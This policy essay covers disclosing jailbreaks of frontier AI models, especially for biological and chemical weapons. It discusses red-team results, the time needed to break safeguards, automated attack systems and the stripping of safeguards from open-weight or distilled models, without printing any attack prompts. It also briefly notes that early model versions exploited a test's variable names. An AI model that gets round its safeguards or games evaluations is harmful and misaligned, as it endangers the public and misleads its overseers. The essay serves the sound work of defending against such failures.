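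Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that the report exists. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that a fix from the maker of a component such as a chip protects nobody until other companies build it into their products and users install it. The early notice is meant to shorten that delay. The team's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, the team withholds technical details and demonstration code until the deadline, so the notice does little to help attackers.

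When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards the report to the affected companies and publishes after 45 days, whether or not they have a fix. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. Before publishing, it tells anyone it trusts who can help, often including companies whose products are not vulnerable. Government Technology reported that when CERT/CC adopted the 45-day rule, it said it would still not publish "exploits", code that shows how to use a flaw.

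The deadline exists because companies may otherwise do nothing. CERT/CC says that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force a fix. Secrecy also protects users less as time passes, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, makes this point about long disclosure windows in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners. It also advises companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against fixing flaws without telling anyone.

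### Why jailbreaks are harder to disclose

A software fix normally removes the flaw, so the finder can publish soon afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early study that fixes for machine-learning systems often remove the flaw only partly. FAR.AI describes in the *AI Security Leaderboard* how developers block the exact prompts that circulate publicly, but the technique behind a prompt often works again in a new form. A researcher who wants to publish a prompt should therefore wait until systematic variations on the attack fail too.

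A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on its rivals' models. If that developer fixes it in five days and the finder publishes it a month later, readers could try it on the models of a second developer that never heard about it. A coordinator handling a software flaw can often work out who is affected by checking which products contain the faulty component. But somebody has to try a jailbreak on each model to learn whether it works there, and an outsider who does so may break each company's terms of use.

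CISA opposes silent fixes partly because software users need to know when to install an update, a reason that does not apply to users of a hosted model. Publication can still help other developers check their own models and let the public judge how well a company protects its product, but it can mostly serve these purposes without including the prompt that bypassed the safeguards.

Most of the danger in publishing a jailbreak also comes from the prompt. CERT/CC can describe a software flaw without releasing the exploit, but a jailbreak prompt is often both the description and the exploit. CSET recommended that researchers provide more working demonstrations, partly because attacks on machine learning were then unreliable and more useful for warning people than for causing harm. That advice is out of date for chatbots, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

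Some developers release a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, for anyone to download. They can't recall the copies, so a fix protects only later versions and people who use the model through a service with its own safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so jailbreaks matter less. A tester who finds a serious weakness in such a model therefore needs to tell the developer before the weights are released, because a disclosure window after release can't give the developer time to protect copies already downloaded.

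Companies that keep their weights private face a related problem. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that others can train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities without its safeguards. If they release the student openly, malicious users have no safeguards to get past. His examples concerned cybersecurity, but a student could acquire knowledge of chemistry or biology in the same way. Fixing a jailbreak in the original model would not affect the student.

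### What to tell whom

These difficulties are easier to handle if the finder divides a finding into parts. Revealing that a jailbreak exists is much less dangerous than revealing the jailbreak itself, and revealing how many days a repair took is hardly dangerous at all. In the table below, "practice" means at least some organisations already do this, though often voluntarily. "Proposal" means someone has recommended it for jailbreaks. Most of the proposals come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

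| Information | The developer | Other affected developers | Government | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | At once (practice) | When a company chooses to share it (practice); at once (proposal) | When a company chooses to share it (practice); at once (proposal) | In published test results (practice); after a fix or an agreed period (proposal) |
| Its severity | With the report (practice) | With the report, on a shared scale (proposal) | With the report, on a shared scale (proposal) | In some test results (practice); for every serious case, on a published scale (proposal) |
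| Time to fix | Known from its own records (practice) | When the fix is ready, with advice on the repair (proposal) | Regular totals for each model (proposal) | Regular totals for each model (proposal) |
| The method | At once and in full (practice) | In confidence, when a company chooses (practice); at once, in confidence (proposal) | On request, from some testers (practice); at once, in confidence (proposal) | In general terms, after a fix or an agreed period (proposal) |
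| Dangerous answers | Through a private channel (practice) | In a secure shared dataset for training classifiers (proposal) | No settled practice | Withheld, apart from redacted samples (practice) |

Each additional recipient of a jailbreak method can leak it. If each of 5 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking it during the disclosure window, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. With 20 recipients, it would be about 33%. The finder could tell all 20 that a serious jailbreak exists and give the method only to those whose models are vulnerable. However, companies may need the method to find out whether their models are vulnerable, so a trusted tester would have to try it for them.

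A longer disclosure window increases the chance that somebody else finds the jailbreak. If that chance were 1% a day, it would be about 7% over a week and 60% over 90 days. A standard 90-day window would be much too long for adjusting a classifier and possibly too short for building a new kind of defence, going by Anthropic's estimates of its own repair times. Finders and developers could instead agree on a date for the first repair and a later date for publication, which would depend on whether variations of the jailbreak still work.

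The hardest problem is what to do when a deadline passes without a fix. Software companies take deadlines seriously because they expect the finder to publish the flaw. No responsible researcher would publish a working method for getting help with biological weapons because a company was slow, and the company knows this. The researcher could still announce that a severe jailbreak had gone unfixed for 45 days. This would embarrass the company without revealing the method, but attackers would also learn that the jailbreak existed.

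### How FAR.AI released its July 2026 results

FAR.AI divided its findings in roughly this way when it compared four companies' models in the *AI Security Leaderboard*. It says it sent frontier companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts of harmful answers. The public version gives the results for each model and domain, describes the techniques in general terms, and includes two shortened transcripts, one on chemistry and one on hacking, without the jailbreaks that produced them.

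Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by filling in a form with their name, organisation and intended use. An impostor could easily invent all three, so the protection depends on how carefully FAR.AI checks each request, which it does not explain.

The companies had little time by software standards. The results date from the week of 13 July, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave were discussing them in public by 3 August, three weeks later. FAR.AI does not say when it sent the advance copy or whether the companies had fixed anything before the report came out. The short notice is much easier to defend than it would have been for a new technique, because most of these techniques were adapted from public sources and determined attackers could already have found them.

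A malicious reader can also use the public results to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI warns that someone refused by one model could look for another with weaker safeguards. On the other hand, xAI had answered Barton-Cooper's private report with only an automated reply, and a published comparison with named competitors is harder to ignore. Business customers can also use it to choose a model. The benefit of publishing probably outweighs the harm here, because an attacker could learn much the same by spending a few hundred dollars on tests.

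### What developers and AISI publish about fixed findings

When testers work under contract, the developer usually decides what the public learns. OpenAI has published the most about individual rounds of fixes, such as those for ChatGPT Agent.

Anthropic's accounts are more useful for comparing successive versions of the safeguards than for following a single finding from report to repair. For example, the public knows little about the jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards, or about how long that repair took.

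AISI tends to report how much effort an attack took and whether it could verify the fix, as it did for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Developers have less reason to volunteer these facts, so AISI's reports are valuable even without technical detail. But AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies, which limits how far it can act against their wishes.

None of these accounts gives the dates of the report, the repair and a successful retest for each biological jailbreak. OpenAI could have published those dates for the seven universal attacks that AISI found on ChatGPT Agent without revealing how any of them worked. Readers could then have seen whether repairs took days or weeks, and whether anyone outside the company had checked them before launch.

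### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers already have one private channel for warning each other. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers weaknesses, including jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to CBRN weapons.

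The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security. They may use it to improve safeguards, design tests, detect misuse or create training data that closes a known safety gap. This makes sharing less risky for a company that fears a competitor will exploit its failures. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

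Outsiders cannot easily tell how much information members of the Frontier Model Forum share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that details of how the sharing was implemented and used were unclear. Three months later, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped improve their models, but it gave no numbers or examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any jailbreak.

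The agreement has two larger gaps. First, SpaceXAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but until SpaceXAI joins, warnings have to reach it some other way. Second, the channel is for companies, so an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has to persuade a member to pass it on.

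### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, is meant to let one researcher warn many organisations at once. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed it after comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The systems' forms asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, but sharing through the Forum is confidential, so outsiders would see little evidence of it even if it were common.

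A researcher using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are required, and a full report can have up to 30. The tool turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests whom to send it to. The researcher can download the file and send it herself or have the tool send it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

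Researchers could report their findings to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports arrive through VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. Its staff and a team that specialises in AI security review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. An unknown researcher thus gains an experienced intermediary who can contact several companies, which an email to a single developer does not provide. However, a report to CERT/CC may not be enough to get a response from the government. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* directs people who want CISA to act to that agency's new system, VINCE-NT.

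FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, could save researchers a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But they released the tool as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but their advice does not commit them to answering the reports.

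FLARE-AI also needs more protection for CBRN findings. It refuses reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs the reporter to the authorities, because merely possessing the material can be a crime. But none of its three opening questions is about weapons, so a well-meaning researcher could attach a full set of dangerous answers and send them to a dozen recipients. The tool could add a fourth question about weapons, with instructions to submit only the developer, model version, subject and severity, and then connect the researcher to one secure recipient for the rest.

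### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports on a scale developed with the frontier companies, and specialists would check the harmful answers. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and agree a limited disclosure window. After the window, it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward from money the companies contributed. It would also release totals for each model, covering how many jailbreaks were found, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

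This would spare outside researchers from having to guess which companies to contact or rely on a developer to judge the severity of its own failure. It would also give the public figures for comparing companies. At present, a company that invites thousands of attacks and publishes the results can look less secure than one that tests little and publishes nothing.

Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that policymakers should strengthen existing channels because this would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the Forum runs one of the existing channels for the companies, and Gleave's organisation tests models and might well work with a clearinghouse. Meserole is probably right about speed, because the companies already have a legal agreement and people who trust each other. But a members' agreement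 gives outsiders no right to submit reports or appeal against a grade.

The clearinghouse would need money from the companies it was supposed to hold to account, and their permission to test each jailbreak on their models. A company that disliked its grades could stop paying. Because the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks and dangerous answers, it would need much stronger security than an ordinary research group. For nuclear findings, it would still need government specialists with access to secret information. A public body such as AISI or CAISI could provide some of this, though researchers who distrust governments might then stay away.

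### Whether to adapt software disclosure or start again

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that the software disclosure process has a 30-year record of getting flaws fixed and protecting the people who report them, but that it needs changes for machine learning. Spam filters are expected to miss some emails, so a single miss is not a flaw, but a reliable way of getting any email past the filter is. Reports therefore have to meet a statistical standard, except for a few failures that a developer cannot accept even once.

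The proposal has four parts. Developers would document what each model should and shouldn't do, so that people could tell a flaw from intended behaviour. The documented scope would grow as people found new uses for the model. Software would help people reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A universal CBRN jailbreak fits this scheme well because the developer's policy already forbids the answers and a tester can measure how often the attack works. The panel would matter most in borderline cases, such as a jailbreak that works on four questions out of ten.

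*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail" for two reasons. First, software catalogues mostly describe products that outsiders can inspect, but AI companies keep their models and training data confidential, so others cannot easily reproduce a weakness or find its cause. Second, weaknesses in AI are generally not specific to one model, and if the same kind of attack works on almost every model, it is unclear who is responsible for fixing it. The paper also finds that schemes for reporting AI incidents concentrate on who was harmed and how, and leave out what defenders need to know about the attacker and the weakness.

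The secrecy objection is weaker for jailbreaks than for some other attacks. A clearinghouse could replay a jailbreak through a company's ordinary interface without seeing the weights, as FAR.AI did when it tested four companies' models. It could confirm that the attack worked but not determine why. Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot see which version of a model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer repairs it. Developers could therefore keep a frozen copy of the vulnerable version until the finder and the coordinator have finished with the case.

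The objection about responsibility also has an answer. Each developer is responsible for its own product, even if nobody is responsible for the general weakness, and CERT/CC already handles software flaws that many companies share. The harder problem is that the coordinator may have to warn every frontier developer about nearly every serious jailbreak, and each warning increases the risk of a leak.

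The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think software disclosure practices need changes to work for AI, and both want an independent body involved. Software practice also allows some cases to stay private. For example, CISA's guide recommends non-public disclosure for software that governments develop for their own use. For CBRN jailbreaks, it seems worth keeping private reporting, a coordinator and a deadline, but not the expectation that technical details will eventually become public.

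### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of negligence claims may discourage companies from acknowledging or recording reports. A dated jailbreak report followed by months without a repair would be useful evidence for people harmed in an attack. A worried company might also avoid grading reports or share as little as possible with others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm involving frontier AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed it from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it was concerned about lawsuits, but not that this concern stops companies from recording jailbreaks. OpenAI pays people to report jailbreaks and has published many of the results.

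Ignoring an emailed report may not help a company in court. The email would still exist, and a plaintiff could argue that never reading a warning about chemical weapons was more careless than investigating it and trying to fix the problem. A cautious lawyer might still advise against writing down a severity grade, because an internal document that calls a jailbreak "critical" is more damaging than an outsider's claim.

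Fear of legal trouble can also limit what companies tell each other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect penalties or lawsuits, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public. An industry body prefers lighter obligations, but these are reasonable questions, and companies can't share CBRN findings confidently until they have answers.

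Lawmakers could protect companies that report jailbreaks while keeping them liable for leaving serious ones unfixed. For example, they might bar plaintiffs from using the fact that a company shared a jailbreak with competitors as evidence against it. A general limit on liability would remove some of the fear of reporting, but also some of the pressure to fix anything. A clearinghouse would also help, because it would keep its own dated copy of every report, so a company would gain little by not keeping one.

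## Deciding whether the results support release

After the last retest, the developer has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model. Besides reviewing which attacks succeeded and which failed, it has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much the model would help them, and how likely somebody is to stop them in time.

### From a jailbreak to an estimate of risk

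Anthropic published such an argument in a February 2026 risk report, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. A new edition replaced the report in August, but the February version clearly shows how a developer uses test results to reach a decision.

Anthropic was most concerned that a non-expert, alone or in a small group, would make a known biological agent that could start a pandemic. It gave chemical weapons lower priority because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do as much harm, and the authorities could intervene after the first few.

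Anthropic expected a biological project to take months and dozens of questions, so it was most concerned about an attacker with a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities mostly intact.

Anthropic then considered how easily someone could get a universal jailbreak. It knew of no public one that had worked on its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025, although its contractors had searched online. On average, more than 100 people a month had been active in its bug bounty. Bounty participants and outside red teams had found private jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

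An attacker might also buy a private jailbreak, misuse an account exempt from the classifiers, ask questions innocent enough to pass them, or steal the model's weights. Anthropic thought each of these unlikely, and it removed another route from the public version. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

A simple formula shows how such an argument fits together:

expected attacks per year = N × J × U × S

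N is the number of people who seriously try each year, and J is the share who obtain a good enough jailbreak. U is the share of those who get the help they need before anyone stops them. S is the share of those who then carry out an attack they could not have managed without the model. If, for illustration, N is 50, J is 4%, U is 50% and S is 1%, multiplying them gives 0.01 attacks per year, or one per century.

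Red teaming mainly provides evidence about J, though it can also provide some about U if the developer leaves account enforcement running during the test. It provides none about N, which is a question for intelligence agencies, and little about S, which depends on laboratory skill, materials and the police. If S were really 10%, the formula would give one attack per decade, and no test of the safeguards would reveal the mistake. The shares may also be linked. People who are good at finding jailbreaks may be good at avoiding detection too, and multiplying averages would then understate the risk.

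### Where the argument is weak

Developers arguing for release can no longer rely much on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. In February, Anthropic took some reassurance from limited tests in which most jailbreaks seemed to have this effect, but Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks caused only small losses in Opus 4.6's performance at its longest reasoning setting.

The assumption about time is uncertain too. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely than months of repeated questions, but was less confident that its safeguards would reduce the risk from a single session.

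Detection has also changed since 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic had given less priority to checking past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results were not useful enough to act on. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But counting the people Anthropic caught does not show how many it missed, so U remains largely a guess.

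Testing the classifiers also can't reveal where they are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. In February, Anthropic had published a list of exemptions for up to 10,000 users at a life-sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The list did not mention the contractors, so the safeguards covered fewer people than its readers would have thought. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and the 133 million exchanges are a measure of exposure, not misuse.

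Outsiders therefore need to check the whole argument as well as the model. METR (2026) did this for another part of the February report, on the risks of automated research, with access to some unpublished material. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. That judgment does not directly apply to the biological argument, but it shows that a reviewer can reject a developer's reasoning without breaking any safeguards. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August edition but had not.

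### What the newest system cards add

If the safeguards fail, the harm still depends on what the model can do. A developer can therefore argue for release partly on the grounds that the model is not capable enough to cause the worst outcomes.

OpenAI used four tests to check whether GPT-6 Astra was approaching "Critical", the level above "High" in biology. In one, the model had to predict how mutations would affect a human protein, using unpublished laboratory results. Astra scored 0.40, below the 0.60 that OpenAI had decided would suggest a Critical ability. Astra also fell short on the other three tests, scoring 0.528 on one with a threshold of 0.600.

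Setting a numerical threshold lets outsiders see how close a model came to it, which they cannot do when a developer gives only its overall judgement. But OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and the tests measure performance on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

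Anthropic has become less certain that the limits of its models' abilities will prevent the worst harm. In February, its argument about novel weapons relied on Opus 4.6's limited abilities, and its strongest safeguards did not yet target that threat. By June, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

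The case for releasing such a model to the public depends more on its safeguards, which now have to stop people with more skill and money than a lone novice. In February, Anthropic recommended a standard for models that could significantly help with novel weapons: even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Public evidence gives little reason to think any developer could meet this standard today.

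### How long the safeguards hold

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

In one comparison, AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, which AISI reports as a roughly 40-fold increase in time.

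This comparison covers only one pair of systems, and AISI does not say whether the same company made both. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. AISI says progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

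Davies attributes the gains mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, because smarter models have not become much harder to break. In a public contest that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be safer without further work.

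A fortyfold increase in effort also does not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of 40. Seven hours of expert work might take a novice weeks, and many people would give up, but someone planning to spend months on a weapon might not.

Most of the figures published later are for other safeguards or other methods. The six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5 in 2026 were for cyber safeguards, so they do not belong in the series for biological safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

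Anthropic reported the newest biological result in October 2026, from an automated red team it had built. It compared this system with the people who had attacked its biological classifiers in bounties between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

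This lets Anthropic find weaknesses sooner and test each fix the same week. It also makes hours of human effort a less reliable measure of safety, because a well-funded attacker could build similar software. But the results are scores on separate questions, so they do not show how long the system would take to find one jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

### Whether delay is enough

People can accept all this evidence and still disagree about release. One argument for release is that safeguards only have to delay and expose attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both release models on roughly this basis. A person building a weapon needs help many times, and each request gives the developer another chance to refuse, notice a pattern or close the account. Most people with violent intentions are not skilled at jailbreaks, and those who are may lose their method when the developer fixes the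 weakness. A rule against releasing any model that experts can break would have blocked every system AISI attacked, including those that help researchers develop medicines.

AISI also argues that safeguards on today's best models cannot keep a given ability from malicious people forever, because the cost of building a model with that ability falls quickly. The safeguards can create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and health services prepare before the ability becomes cheap and common. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, described the improvement in safeguards as "a really positive story", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

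The opposing view is that no repeatable failure is acceptable when the possible harm is mass death. Only one skilled person has to find a jailbreak that works every time, and then anyone who obtains it can use it. Detection may come too late, because banning an account does not take back the answers the user already has. Society also cannot learn safely from experience, because an epidemic might be the first clear evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

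A risk described as "very low" may still be unacceptable, because even a very small probability can mean a large expected loss. Anthropic quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. If one attack per century killed as many people, the average toll would be 70,000 to 130,000 deaths a year, though most attacks would probably do far less harm.

Anthropic accepts several premises of this stricter view. It says that even a modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, that defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and that there may be little warning. thezvi defends a related principle, that developers should respect the thresholds they set in advance even when they later think crossing one should not count, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to make exceptions. He does not defend a ban on every model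 with a repeatable failure.

The argument that safeguards need only delay attackers is persuasive for a novice who works alone and needs months of help, but much weaker for an expert who needs one answer or a group that can pay somebody to find a jailbreak. The stricter view accounts for these attackers, but no developer has shown that it can prevent its safeguards from failing repeatedly. Anyone who holds that view should therefore want developers to keep the most dangerous abilities out of public models, either by removing the knowledge or by giving access only to people they have vetted, as Anthropic partly does with Mythos.

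### What no developer can fix alone

Someone refused by one model can try another. Suppose four equally capable models would take an attacker 5 hours, 5 hours, 30 minutes and 10 minutes to break. The attacker needs to break only the last one, so increasing the first model's time from 5 hours to 10 would not slow the attacker down. Better safeguards on one model help most when that model is clearly more capable than the alternatives.

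Developers' own risk estimates can fail to account for much weaker safeguards elsewhere in the market. Anthropic assessed how much its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and how high the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. Neither estimate describes the actual market, with its mix of stronger and weaker safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still to protect. A team led by Steph Guerra at RAND tested several in 2026 and found that their capabilities were quite close to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. But most of the case for delay and detection does not apply to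 downloaded models, because the developer can no longer monitor or repair them.

In late 2025, AISI used outside data on general ability to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If the gap in biology is similar, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep an ability out of reach for less than a year, unless open-model developers also found a way to withhold it.

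Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing material that contains it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of about 7 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool, so filtering protects mainly against people who do not already have the right documents.

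The results are less encouraging for specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that its effects would not necessarily survive further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could restore excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, and that a simple probe could detect dual-use information already present in the model. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of open models such as Evo 2 rely on filtering to prevent misuse. A sequence model may be able to use related sequences to infer what was filtered out, whereas a language model that has never read a laboratory procedure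 has less information from which to infer it.

Keeping a biological model private may not be enough either. SecureBio tested whether AI agents could rebuild such models from published papers, and OpenAI reports that Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If general models become good at this, developers of dangerous biological tools will have to consider what their papers reveal as well as who can download the tools.

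RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that work together. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of customers and orders for biological materials. Another three are meant to deter attackers by providing early warning, tracing attacks to their source, and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. Several of the nine measures lose much of their effect if the United States acts alone.

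### What the rules require

Governments could set a minimum standard for all developers. The main arrangements in Britain, the European Union, California and New York set different expectations, and none includes a public deadline for fixing a jailbreak.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside testing of safeguards | Deadline for fixing a jailbreak | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AISI and CAISI | Voluntary | When the developer and the institute agree to it | None made public | No general duty |
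| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; the code is a voluntary way to comply | Expected under the code, with exceptions | None | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Not required | None | A safety framework |

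*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have signed memoranda with the UK government that include commitments to work with AISI. AISI's red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of biological vulnerabilities in 2025, so voluntary access can lead to fixes. But a developer can decline a test, or release a model before AISI has checked the last fix.

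The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce serious risks. The code of practice explains how they can comply. It calls for independent outside evaluation except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so regulators can learn much more than the public. A company that does not sign the code must still show that it complies with the Act.

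California's law focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state could enforce a company's promise in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within ten days, but the law does not require the company to make that promise. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include deaths and injuries from a catastrophic risk, but not every successful red-team attack, so a developer can find and fix a universal jailbreak before release without reporting it as an incident. New York's law is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

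Laws can also miss some important developers. The rules proposed by Anthropic (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but it could also exempt a modestly funded laboratory that released a highly capable open-weight model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

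### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also act after release, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 over cyber rather than biological safeguards. When Anthropic launched the model in June, it said the model's classifiers were effective at detecting cyber requests, which it routed to the less capable Opus 4.8. It had also given these classifiers a larger safety margin than those on its other models.

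According to CNAS, the government issued an order after reports of a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5. Anthropic could do this because it ran the model on systems it controlled. An order could not have recalled downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The suspension also affected legitimate users, which is a reason to reserve this step for serious failures.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked, so finding one can't be the test for suspending a model. Officials would have to judge how severe a jailbreak is, perhaps on a scale like Anthropic's draft for cyber jailbreaks, and how soon the developer could fix it. With a biological jailbreak, they would probably have to decide before anyone knew whether the model's answers worked in a laboratory. It would help if governments and developers agreed in advance on what evidence justifies a suspension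 and what the developer must show before the model returns.
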